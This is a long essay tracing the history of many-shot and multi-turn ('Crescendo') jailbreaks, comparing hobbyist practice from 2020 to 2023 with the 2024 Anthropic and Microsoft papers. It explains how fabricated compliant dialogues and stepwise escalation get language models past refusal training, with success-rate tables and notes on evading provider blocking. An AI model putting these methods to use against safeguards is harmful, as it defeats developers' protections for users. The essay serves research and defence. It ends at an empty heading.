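# Many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks: what hobbyists did before 2024 and what published research added

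## The two methods and how to judge who came first

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Two jailbreak methods became public on 2 April 2024. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with up to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, a paper from Microsoft, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) led a chatbot toward a refused request in small steps and named the method Crescendo. The first paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the second at the security conference USENIX Security.

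Hobbyists, meaning people who attack chatbots out of curiosity or for fun rather than for research or paid work, were trading jailbreaks well before 2024. Whether they already had the many-shot and multi-turn methods depends on what counts as the same method, which depends on how a model processes its input.

### What a chat model reads

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a likely next token. It then adds that token to the sequence and repeats. Given the first half of a recipe, a plain language model will produce something like the second half. A chat model instead continues a conversation in which each message has a role, usually "user" or "assistant".

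The difference is smaller than it looks in the chat window. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for running open models, explains in *Templates for Chat Models* that chat models still work on one linear sequence of tokens and have no built-in handling of roles. Software therefore puts special markers around each message to show who is speaking. The markers vary from model to model, and Hugging Face warns that a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. Many models also need a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message, because chat is "just a special kind of text" to these models, as Hugging Face puts it.

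A model receives a conversation as a transcript and has no separate memory of having taken part in it. Anthropic's API, the interface through which other people's programs use its Claude models, stores nothing between requests, so a developer sends the whole conversation again each time. Anthropic's *Request and response examples for the Messages API*, in a copy from May 2024, told developers that the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude and could be synthetic. Anthropic's current documentation gives the same advice. A developer might invent these turns innocently, to show the model what a good answer looks like. On some models, the API now rejects a request that ends in a half-written assistant answer, but it still accepts complete invented turns earlier in the conversation.

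Models learn to refuse through training. After a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it further on example dialogues and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. Part of this training makes the model follow instructions, and another part makes it decline certain requests. A model can have the first part without the second. Anil and colleagues used such a "helpful-only" model to write the compliant answers for their experiments. Refusal training makes a refusal the likely continuation of certain kinds of request, but it need not remove the model's ability to write other answers. A jailbreak makes one of those other continuations more likely.

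In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or pattern from examples in its input, with no change to its weights, the numbers set by training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) traces the first demonstration of this to OpenAI's GPT-3. Each example in the prompt is called a "shot", so a prompt with a handful of them is "few-shot". Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, describes a harmless case from Google involving Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could not translate into Kalamang unaided, but with a grammar manual and some example sentences in the prompt, it learned to do so about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The model loses this ability in a new conversation without the manual.

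### The growth of context windows

The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how many examples a prompt can hold. At the start of 2023 it was about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. The conversation so far and the reply both count toward the limit. Microsoft (2023) warned developers that with the original ChatGPT model, a prompt of 3,000 tokens left room for a reply of only about 1,000.

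The limit then rose fast. In May 2023, Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced an increase from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens for Claude, or around 75,000 words. A month later, the software developer Willison noted in *Running OpenAI's large context models using llm* (2023) that OpenAI had raised GPT-3.5's limit from 4,000 tokens to 16,000. By late November, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens and the newest Claude 200,000, according to Willison's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023). In February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted up to a million tokens, and had tested ten million in its research.

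In the spring of 2024, however, most people could not send a model a million tokens, which limited what hobbyists could do. According to Gartenberg, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a standard window of 128,000 tokens, and only a limited group of developers and business customers could use the full million.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, fitted a line to the longest context windows released between mid-2023 and mid-2025 and found growth of about thirtyfold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from tenfold to fiftyfold. Growth has since slowed among the leading commercial models. AI Central's *The million token models* counts five leading models that reached a million tokens in a single quarter in early 2026. Willison's (2026) *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports that Anthropic made the full million generally available on both models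 at its standard price in March of that year, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same figure for a model released in September. Windows of this length were limited to experimental access when the two papers came out and are now an ordinary product feature.

### The two methods

Suppose a company has trained a model never to recommend pineapple on pizza. Ask it directly and it declines.

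In many-shot jailbreaking, a user writes a long script of invented exchanges between customers and an assistant. One customer asks for topping advice, and the assistant recommends pineapple. Another asks about a children's party and gets the same answer. After perhaps two hundred such exchanges, the user adds the real question, about tonight's pizza, and sends everything to the model as one prompt. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's plain-language summary of the research, reports that the model still refuses to recommend pineapple after only a handful of exchanges, but tends to continue the pattern and recommend it after a very large number (the researchers tried up to 256). The user can also have another model write the script.

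Someone using Crescendo builds follow-up requests from the model's own replies and doesn't invent any material. For example, the user first asks about the history of pizza in North America, and the model's answer mentions pineapple among other toppings. The user asks for more about pineapple, then asks how cooks balanced its sweetness, and later asks for all of this as a short menu for the weekend. Each message looks harmless on its own. If the model refuses, the user can reword the last message and try again. Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

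In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes the model's past answers, whereas Crescendo gets the model to write them itself. In both cases, by the time the decisive request arrives, the model is continuing a transcript in which the assistant has already complied with related requests. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works through a model's tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially text it generated itself, an explanation close to the idea behind many-shot jailbreaking.

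For the user, though, the two methods are quite different. Crescendo needs only an ordinary chat window. The basic many-shot attack needs the API because, as Anil and colleagues point out, ChatGPT and Claude's chat site did not let users insert invented turns into the chat history. A hobbyist on those sites could at most type a made-up dialogue as plain text in a single message. A many-shot prompt is also full of the material a developer's filter is meant to catch, while each message from a Crescendo user can pass as harmless.

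Some attacks share features of both methods. Russinovich and colleagues mention one that inserts a single invented conversation of several turns into the history, whereas many-shot jailbreaking inserts a hundred or more separate question-and-answer pairs. If the test is who wrote the assistant's answers, this attack belongs with fabricated dialogues, no matter how gradually the invented conversation escalates.

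### Tests for a precedent

An earlier practice should count as a full precedent only if it has a dated record from before 2 April 2024, uses the same mechanism, and is comparable in length.

A dated record is something fixed at the time, such as a forum post, an archived page, a collection of prompts with known collection dates, or a paper with a submission history. A later recollection of having used a method in 2022 is weaker evidence, though not worthless. Using the publication date as the cut-off is slightly arbitrary, because Anthropic had briefed other AI developers before publishing its paper, and some hobbyists' work is no doubt older than any post about it. But it treats both sides alike by excluding unpublished notebooks and unsaved chats. A search of surviving records can therefore only give a minimum for what people were doing.

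Dating the papers' contents also takes some care. Russinovich and colleagues revised their paper in September 2024 and again in February 2025. The current version includes results on Meta's Llama 3 70B, which Epoch AI's table dates to 18 April 2024, so some of its content was added after the paper was first published.

Hobbyist work used the same mechanism as many-shot jailbreaking if it included invented exchanges in which the assistant complies. It used the same mechanism as Crescendo if it was a real conversation that moved toward the refused request by building on the model's replies. This test excludes much famous hobbyist work. The "Do Anything Now" prompts, for instance, typically put instructions to ignore the rules into a single message, with no series of past answers for the model to continue. A dialogue typed into one message as plain text still counts, because Anthropic describes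 its method as a faux dialogue inside a single prompt.

Length is an awkward test because it affects the two methods so unevenly. Crescendo needs only a few turns, and *PsychoPass* (2026), which automates the attack, stops at eight. A conversation that short could fit in the context windows of early 2023, so a hobbyist could have done everything Crescendo does on the first public version of ChatGPT.

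Many-shot jailbreaking at full scale, by contrast, needed a long context window. Anil and colleagues tested attacks of up to about 70,000 tokens. If those were the prompts with 256 exchanges, each exchange took around 270 tokens, and a 4,000-token window would have held about fifteen of them, with no room for a reply. More exchanges would fit if they were shorter, but a script of several hundred full answers was too long for the models most people used until Claude's window grew in May 2023. That left less than eleven months in which a hobbyist could have been the first to use the method at full scale.

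Anil and colleagues credit two groups who studied the short version of the attack, which uses a few examples rather than hundreds, in 2023 under the names "In-Context Attack" and "Few-Shot Hacking". They treat the long version separately because the usual safety training worked against short prompts and failed against long ones, so a developer who had tested only a few examples would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, later found context length to be the main factor in whether such attacks work. These findings seem a good enough reason to keep length as part of the test. A short fabricated dialogue from 2022 can still be a precedent for the idea, but not for the finding that a large number of examples can overcome safety training.

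The two papers also claim different degrees of novelty. Anil and colleagues call their attack "newly feasible", and Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that others may already have found it independently. Russinovich and colleagues call Crescendo a novel jailbreak and a new class of multi-turn attack, while acknowledging that many users had published jailbreaks on X and other sites and that earlier papers had used several turns. An old forum post showing patient escalation would therefore weaken Microsoft's claim more than an old fabricated dialogue would weaken Anthropic's.

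### What research can add to a practice

A paper on an existing practice can still contribute by naming, measuring, explaining or automating it, or by offering a tested defence against it. A given paper may do only some of these.

A shared name lets people who have never met work on the same method. In June 2026, *PsychoPass* still used the name "Crescendo" and referred readers to the original paper for the full algorithm. Its attacks came from the automated version of Crescendo in PyRIT, a public tool, so nobody had to think of the next question, and other researchers can run the same procedure on other models.

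Hobbyists' evidence is usually weakest on measurement. A screenshot shows that a jailbreak worked once, but not how many attempts failed or whether the same approach works on other requests or models. A study can set the requests in advance, count the failures and publish a figure that others can check. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, for example, reproduced a central measurement from Anthropic's many-shot study on a newer model.

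A plausible explanation becomes useful when it predicts something not yet observed. Many users could have guessed that a chatbot tends to continue in the direction a conversation has taken. A useful version of that guess would predict, for example, that performance on harmless tasks should improve with added examples along the same kind of curve as jailbreak success.

Defences are the hardest of the five for an outsider to supply. Somebody typing into a chat window cannot retrain the model, or put a filter in front of it, and compare the results before and after. Developers can, but a company can also block one prompt that circulated on a forum without learning whether the method behind it still works, so an unannounced patch does not by itself count as a tested defence.

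## Fabricated dialogues before long context windows, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, writing both sides of a conversation was the ordinary way to get a language model to chat. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that summer, continued text and had no built-in roles for a user and an assistant, so anyone who wanted a chatbot had to write the opening of a chat and let the model continue it. *GPT-3*, a blog post from July 2020, described this as how one "programs" the model. Gwern, in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction*, a long collection of early experiments, likewise described teaching GPT-3 through examples and dialogue instead of training it.

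### Writing the chatbot's lines

A fabricated dialogue could be as short as two lines. In Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a tutorial dated 25 August 2020, the developer Miguel Grinberg built a chatbot in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out the model, which was essentially one large text box. He typed a greeting from a human and a cheerful reply from an AI, both made up, and then the label "Human:" to open the next line. Those two lines were all the "training" the bot got. Grinberg had kept them informal to make the bot fun, and he told readers who wanted a more serious one to rewrite them.

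Grinberg's program had to send the whole text back after each reply, as with today's APIs. ParlAI's *GPT3*, a manual page from a toolkit for dialogue research, describes the same procedure, and a University of Waterloo exercise suggests that students build the transcript as one string, with lines labeled "me:" and "you:". Anyone who controlled that string could change an old reply or invent a new one.

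On 19 August 2020, six days before the Twilio tutorial, a hobbyist called Rhaomi explained the trick on the discussion site MetaFilter, in the thread *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020). Rhaomi suggested that players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game whose paid version ran on GPT-3, skip the game's own scenarios, introduce the desired conversation as if it already existed online, and write its first couple of lines, with labels for the human and the machine. Players could edit a disappointing reply or ask for another. Rhaomi had used the game to produce a mock podcast transcript.

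A dated record therefore shows a hobbyist recommending invented model replies more than three and a half years before Anthropic's paper, but it doesn't include a refusal by the model. The GPT-3 of 2020 had not gone through the refusal training that later chat models received, so a script with a rude assistant produced more rudeness with no refusal to overcome. Packt's *Creating chatbots*, from a book on GPT-3, treats rudeness as a style setting that a reader can change by describing the bot as rude and sarcastic instead of friendly and polite, or by changing the sample dialogue. The scripts were also short. Rhaomi believed AI Dungeon used only the last 1,000 characters of a prompt, perhaps a dozen lines of chat.

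Players of AI Dungeon belonged to a wider role-play scene, where people shape a character by supplying sample dialogue and correcting its replies. This scene is the most likely place to find fabricated dialogues used against refusals before 2024, but there are few dated records. The MetaFilter post documents the tools and a harmless use of them. Some role-players may plausibly have later used the same tools to get past a refusal, but this is a guess without a dated example.

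### The same device with the opposite aim

Anthropic used invented conversations to make a model better behaved. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) started with models that only continued text and put a prompt in front of every exchange. The prompt contained 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words, between a person and an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc, before they had built any tests.

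However, the assistant never refuses anything in the 14 conversations, so they contain no example of it turning down a dangerous request. Askell and colleagues then tested whether the models favoured the better response in around 200 pairs, about fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. The prompt improved the harmlessness scores too. They attribute this to the model picking up a general character from the conversations and extending it to situations the conversations didn't cover.

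The prompt also reduced toxicity, as measured by an automatic detector. Without it, larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones, but they improved the most with the prompt when the starting text was itself toxic. People who compared the models in conversation also seemed to prefer the full prompt to a version with a single example conversation. This was an early hint that the number of examples matters, though it was based on few comparisons.

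One part of the paper helps explain why an invented dialogue works. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt will expect 64 next. If a developer instead trains the model on that list, it will not start its next text with 64, because training has only shifted its general expectations about what text looks like. In Askell and colleagues' notation, training changes P(X), the probability of some text X, while a prompt such as a fabricated dialogue supplies the context C in P(X|C), the probability of X given C.

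They also found a way to move the effect of the prompt into the model's weights, which they called context distillation. They trained a new model without the prompt to match the original model with the prompt, by minimising

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the new one, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The distilled model did nearly as well: human judges preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time.

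The prompt was long for its time. At the rate Anthropic later gave for its 100,000-token window, its 4,600 words come to roughly 6,100 tokens, about three quarters of the 8,192 tokens these models could take in. Three of the researchers, Yuntao Bai, Deep Ganguli and Jared Kaplan, also co-wrote the many-shot paper in 2024. Anthropic had therefore steered a model with a long series of invented exchanges well before it published an attack that did the same but changed how the invented assistant behaved.

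The benign use continued after chatbots became common. *In-Context Alignment* (August 2023) took the version of Meta's Llama 2 without chat training and got it to answer like an assistant by placing relevant questions and answers before each new question. The examples could take up 3,000 tokens of a 4,000-token window, leaving the rest for the reply.

### Who could still write the assistant's turns

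When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, the website managed the transcript, and users could enter only their own messages.

Programmers could still write the model's side of a conversation themselves. OpenAI's chat API, introduced in March 2023, took a list of messages, each with a role and some text. According to University of Waterloo notes for students on this interface, the list can be a true record of a conversation, a fictitious one or a mixture. In their example, the programmer has written an assistant message stating that the Los Angeles Dodgers won the 2020 World Series, and the user then asks where it was played. That question makes sense only because the assistant message is there.

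| From | Interface | Could a user write the model's past replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 Playground and API | Yes, for people OpenAI had admitted to its beta |
| Mid-2020 | AI Dungeon, custom scenario | Yes, in a short prompt, for $10 a month after a free week |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT website | Only as text inside the user's own message |
| March 2023 | OpenAI chat API | Yes, as messages with the assistant role |
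| 2023 | Claude website | Only as text inside the user's own message |

Most people who used chatbots that refused requests therefore did so through websites that no longer let them write the assistant's turns. A hobbyist with an API account could still invent those turns, but OpenAI charged for input as well as output, so a long script cost money every time the user sent it.

Before the chat API, OpenAI offered models such as text-davinci-003 that were trained to follow instructions but still took a single block of text as input. ParlAI's manual lists text-davinci-003 under the same interface as the older GPT-3 models. A fabricated dialogue could be a real jailbreak on a model like this, because the dialogue had to overcome some training and the user still controlled every line.

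### What forum users remembered

One user on OpenAI's developer forum was probably describing that middle period in a thread titled *Jailbreaking research out of Anthropic*, which was about the many-shot paper. The user found the method quite similar to how people had jailbroken models before ChatML, OpenAI's format for marking the speakers in a chat. The user recalled that it had been easy to get any model to say horrible things by "priming" it with a dialogue that implicitly supported the behaviour.

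A second user thought the finding was "kind of obvious" and recalled an earlier forum post about breaking a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions) by filling the context with as much believable example conversation as possible. The post no longer came up in a search, and the user wondered whether the forum had unlisted it.

Both users wrote these recollections after hearing about the paper, and a published result often looks obvious once someone has explained it. Neither gives an example that a reader could check. The first account is still credible as a description of the general practice, because it fits the 2020 tutorials and because a text-continuing model could not tell a real reply from an invented one. The word "any" is harder to accept, because the user gives no count of attempts or failures and models of that period differed a lot in how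 much safety training they had.

The second account matters more for the question of who came first, because it describes filling the context with example conversation, which is very close to many-shot jailbreaking. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, so the lost post was at most about five months older than Anthropic's paper. Its aim may also have been different. The discussion it belonged to was about protecting a GPT's instructions, and the same user said that flooding newer models with context would at least defeat the system message (the developer's standing instructions), even if it did not defeat the model's training. Making a model lose track of its instructions is easier than making it give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The post could be the closest precedent on record if it turned up with its date and text intact, but until then there is only a plausible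 report of a precedent.

### Attacks with a handful of examples

The credit that Anthropic gives for first proposing the short version of its attack is rather generous.

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023), first released in May 2023, sorts known attacks into types and calls one of them "few-shot hacking". Its example is a short list of sentences with the wrong labels, so that a pleasant sentence counts as negative and an insulting one as positive, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The false examples change the task the model infers from the prompt. Fabricated dialogues use in-context learning in the same way, but this example contains no conversation with an assistant and no request that the model would normally refuse.

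Rao and colleagues also used "jailbreak" in a broader sense. They counted a translation program told to produce Spanish as jailbroken if a user got it to produce Hindi. In the first version of the paper, they wrote 49 attack prompts by hand, drawing on Twitter posts, videos and earlier research, and ran them on four models across tasks such as translation and summarising. A simple automatic test checked whether the output still did the developer's task. By that test, attacks on classification, the kind of task in their few-shot example, never succeeded. Attacks that gave the model a role or an imaginary situation worked best, and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) resisted most attempts.

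The test had trouble with few-shot hacking. Two of the models, OPT and BLOOM, tended to respond by inventing more examples, and a model that does this has stopped doing its task whether or not an attack caused it. Rao and colleagues later expanded the collection to 3,700 prompts for the version published at a conference in May 2024. The paper is most useful as evidence about hobbyists because its source material shows that people on social media were attacking these systems before the researchers tried to organize the attacks. It does not show that any of those people used fabricated dialogues.

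A clear match in mechanism came in October 2023, from Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Their "In-Context Attack" placed a few harmful requests, each with a full compliant answer, in front of the request they wanted the model to answer. They tried it on Vicuna-7b, a small open chat model, with 100 harmful requests. The attack success rate here is the share of those requests that got through:

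| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 31% | 44% |

Wei and colleagues picked the five examples at random, so a more careful choice might have worked better. They also tried examples in which the answer was only an agreeable opening sentence. Vicuna then wrote a similar sentence and stopped, which they counted as a failure. The model was copying the form of the examples, as one would expect if the attack worked through in-context learning.

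They compared it with an existing attack that automatically searches for a string of characters to add to a request. That attack succeeded on 99% of the requests but took about half an hour for each, while theirs took five seconds. A filter that blocks improbable text stopped all of the existing attack's strings because they were gibberish, but it let through all of the invented exchanges, which were in ordinary language.

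The same method also worked as a defence. When Wei and colleagues put one or two examples of an assistant refusing before the conversation, the success rate of the computer-generated strings on Vicuna fell from 91% to 6%. The defence was weaker against an attacker who knew about it. In a later version of the paper, the attack searched for its strings with the refusing examples already in place, and two refusals reduced its success rate only from 95% to 75%. Against a longer fabricated dialogue with ten harmful examples, two refusals reduced the success rate only from 87% to 56%.

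In the October paper, Wei and colleagues described the effect of a malicious context as unexplored. A few months later, a forum user called the effect obvious. Both could be right, because users may well have known that a bad example conversation led to bad answers even though nobody had published how often it did.

The later version, which cites work from April 2024 and so came out after the many-shot paper, went up to 20 examples and added GPT-4. The three small open models it tested had windows of 4,096 tokens, which held at most 15 examples, or ten for Llama 2 because of its long system message. GPT-4 had more room. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, its results were:

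| Examples in the prompt | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, share of requests answered | 0% | 1% | 46% | 79% | 81% |

If Wei and colleagues had tested GPT-4 in 2023 with the one to five examples they used on Vicuna, they would have found almost nothing and might have concluded that it was safe from this kind of attack. A hobbyist who tried a few invented exchanges on GPT-4 and gave up could have drawn the same conclusion. The number of examples needed can vary, though. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, June 2024) reported success rates above 80% on two small Llama models with a refined version of the few-example attack.

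## What hobbyists told interviewers, and what prompt collections recorded

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* about how and why they made language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was only weeks old. That makes them better evidence than the comments of forum users who found Anthropic's result obvious, since those users were looking back from 2024.

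### Who took part

Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee for the names of others. They stopped after 28 interviews because new ones were adding little. This is a sensible way to study a small scene, but it favours people who post in public and know one another.

The participants included an artist, a game designer, a student and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. They also included professors, research scientists and a penetration tester, who is paid to break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Some worked at Microsoft or Google. To protect anonymity, Inie and colleagues listed the jobs separately from the participant numbers, so a reader usually can't tell whether a quotation comes from a hobbyist or a professional. The study is good evidence of what people were doing to chatbots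 at the time, but weaker evidence about hobbyists in particular.

The participants didn't agree on a name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and only two called it jailbreaking. At least 18 other terms came up in the interviews, including scrying and spellcasting. A search of old posts for the word "jailbreak" will therefore miss some of the practice.

### From recordings to a list of techniques

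In the interviews, Inie and colleagues asked participants to share their screens and explain what they were doing as they attacked a model. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video (nearly 27 hours) and transcribed it with speech-recognition software.

Two of the researchers labelled the first three interviews together. They then invited one of those interviewees to become a co-author because they valued his knowledge of the social questions. The three divided up the next ten interviews and labelled two more together to keep their labels consistent, and one person labelled the remaining 13. They started without a fixed list of labels and ended with 265, attached to more than 2,000 passages. They drew up a list of techniques from the passages about strategies and tools, then reread those passages to check that their descriptions matched what interviewees had said.

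The final taxonomy has 12 strategies in five categories. The techniques below total 35 if one that appears under two strategies is counted once.

| Category | Strategies | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encode; prompt injection; stylizing | 14 |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | 6 |
| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | 3 |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | 7 |
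| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | 5 |

Most of these techniques fit into a single message. A user might write the request in code, ask for the answer as a poem or give the model a persona with no restrictions. Only a few depend on earlier messages in the conversation.

The taxonomy doesn't show how common each technique was. Inie and colleagues wanted to map the range of what people did, and they argue that a method used by only one person still counts. They mostly use loosely defined words rather than numbers: "most" means more than 14 participants, "several" or "many" means seven to 13, "some" means four to six, and "few" means two or three.

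### More and more paper clips

"Escalating" is one of the techniques under persuasion and manipulation. The example comes from participant P24, a man in his thirties with a PhD, who had repeatedly tried to get a model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips. (The idea comes from a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal too far.)

P24 normally began by asking how to get as many paper clips as possible, and the model would suggest something ordinary, such as building a factory and marketing the product. He then asked for larger and larger amounts, perhaps a thousand tons and then a million, and the model kept answering. Usually it would explain how to convert all matter on Earth into paper clips only after these intermediate requests.

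This was a real conversation that moved in small steps toward something the model tended to withhold. But P24 only raised the quantity each time, so unlike someone using Crescendo, he could have written all of his requests in advance.

Another of P24's methods is closer to Crescendo, because the follow-up builds on text the model has produced. He asked for a forum post without describing it as negative, then asked the model to make the post more unpleasant. He reported that the model almost always complied. Inie and colleagues list this example under "Switching genres", next to poems and games, so readers who check only the escalation entry will miss it.

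Both passages appear in the first version of the paper, which Inie and colleagues posted on 10 November 2023, nearly five months before the Crescendo paper. They revised the paper in December 2024 and published it in the journal *PLOS ONE* the following month. In the revised version, they link escalation to what researchers later called the foot-in-the-door technique, and cite a February 2024 study of jailbreaks by Wang, Xie and colleagues. The 2023 text doesn't make this comparison. P24 had therefore described the practice before researchers gave it the psychological name, which Microsoft's paper also used.

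The interviews are much weaker evidence of how well escalation worked. P24 did not say how many times he tried or failed. He also did not describe asking for the final answer directly, which would have shown whether the gradual approach was needed. Inie and colleagues write that several participants used the context to build an argument, either by escalating or by the opposite, a surprise attack. Because "several" covers both approaches, we don't know how many participants escalated. P24's job is also unknown, so the study's clearest early description of escalation may not come from a hobbyist.

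Still, the description dates from more than a year before Microsoft named the method, and it shows people leading a model step by step. The forum-post example also meets the test of mechanism if the model would have refused a direct request for the unpleasant version, but the quotation doesn't show whether it would have.

### Examples, retries and fresh starts

The interviews contain less about the idea behind many-shot jailbreaking. The taxonomy lists "give examples" as a way of styling a prompt, alongside formal language and capital letters. Participant P10 said that when a prompt didn't work, giving the model some examples to continue would fix the problem 90% of the time.

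P10 was describing in-context learning and had noticed how well it worked. But P10 didn't mean the 90% literally, and didn't say that the examples were conversations or that the problem was a refusal. Prompts at that time also couldn't hold hundreds of full answers.

Another participant, P26, did put an invented exchange into a prompt. P26 was targeting an agent, a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use. As a practical joke on whoever was asking the question, P26 wanted to make the program repeat the same search forever without giving an answer. The prompt opened with a fake input, a fake output and a fake separator, so that the text after them looked like a new set of instructions. The invented output served to make the earlier task look finished, whereas many-shot jailbreaking uses invented exchanges as examples of compliance for the model to copy.

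One of the 265 labels is "strategy: fictional conversation", so somebody had probably described using an invented dialogue. The final taxonomy has no technique with that name, and the label could refer to a false chat history or to characters talking in a story.

"Regenerate response" means asking for another reply to the same prompt. A model's output is partly random, so a second or tenth attempt can differ from the first. Participant P16 described people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get a toxic one 12 times and conclude that the model is "12% toxic". That figure is effectively an attack success rate per attempt, but it applies to a single prompt that had already produced something toxic, so it is a poor measure of the model as a whole. Later studies measured how much retries help.

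"Clean slate" means starting a new session to get rid of the conversation so far. P10 explained that a user might want to do this because, once werewolves enter a story, the model won't return to what the user was trying to do, and the only remedy is to undo turns until the werewolves are gone. Participants evidently knew that early turns steer later ones, which is the same effect that someone who escalates relies on.

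One participant, P28, also expected attacks that exploit doubt about what is appropriate to outlast blunt instructions to ignore the rules. Inie and colleagues present this as a forecast that attacks through dialogue would become more common, which was a good guess but goes a little further than what he said.

### What the participants did not keep

Most participants did not keep their prompts or the model's replies in any organised way, although many thought they should. P01 described a jumble of notes and documents, and said much of the record was in his head. P13 had notes on his computer and some discussion threads on GitHub. The community shared knowledge mostly through screenshots scattered around the internet, and a few people collected examples in blog posts.

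Apart from the professionals, most participants estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, which is enough time for a long conversation. A screenshot of the final answer may leave out everything that led up to it, so escalation is harder to record this way than most techniques. Anyone repeating the attack would need the earlier messages, and the model might answer them differently the next time.

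Credit is also hard to trace. P10, who had published a collection of examples, was anxious to make clear that most were other people's work. The date of a post like that shows when a method was in circulation, but someone else may have invented it earlier.

### Where shared prompts first appeared

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on Reddit, Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. These came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one jailbreak.

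Shen and colleagues traced how prompts spread by measuring the edit distance between every pair, which is the number of characters to add, remove or replace to turn one prompt into the other. They sorted similar prompts into 131 groups and looked at where each group first appeared. Prompts usually began on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The original "Do Anything Now" prompt, for instance, appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and Discord channels about a month later.

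In early 2023, jailbreak prompts normally appeared first on Reddit or Discord, but this pattern did not last all year. From September, more than three quarters of the jailbreak prompts in the collection came from websites, and two of the newer large groups appeared only on a site called FlowGPT.

Some users tried to stop their prompts from spreading. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments on Discord and found users explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

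They had reason to worry. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the 11 largest groups on successive versions of GPT-3.5, using questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that got an answer, fell from 67% on the June 2023 version to 10% on the November version. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a prompt that had stopped working, so OpenAI had apparently blocked the prompts themselves, whatever the user was asking for. Small changes got around much of this blocking. Random typos in a tenth of the words raised the most effective prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%.

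A delay of 142 days matters a good deal for claims about who was first. If Discord users had begun sharing a method in mid-November 2023 and it had taken that long to reach Reddit, it would have appeared there on the day the Anthropic and Microsoft papers came out. A historian who relied on Reddit would have concluded that hobbyists and researchers found the method at the same time. Shen and colleagues could measure this delay only because they had joined the Discord servers involved. They covered six, which they found by searching for servers connected with ChatGPT.

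The collection also has fewer than ten jailbreak prompts from December 2022, when Inie and colleagues were already interviewing people who had methods to demonstrate. Many of the first jailbreaks circulated on Twitter, but the collection's only prompts from there are in a set of 50 that other researchers had extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit, and none of those counted as a jailbreak.

The procedure is poorly suited to recording gradual conversations. Shen and colleagues extracted prompts that people had posted in a standard layout, such as a table, so they could easily miss an attack that a user described in ordinary prose. They also grouped prompts by wording, so if two people escalated in the same way, one about pizza and the other about paper clips, their messages would share hardly any text and end up in separate groups.

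The collection was more likely to include fabricated dialogues, because a user can put a whole script into one prompt. But its jailbreaks were short, averaging 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Among the 11 largest groups of jailbreaks, the group with the longest prompts averaged 1,122 tokens. If an invented exchange takes roughly 270 tokens, an average jailbreak had room for two exchanges, and an average prompt in that group had room for about four. A few prompts may have been much longer, but scripts with hundreds of exchanges were clearly not a common form of jailbreak in these places in 2023.

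### Prompts with a blank for the question

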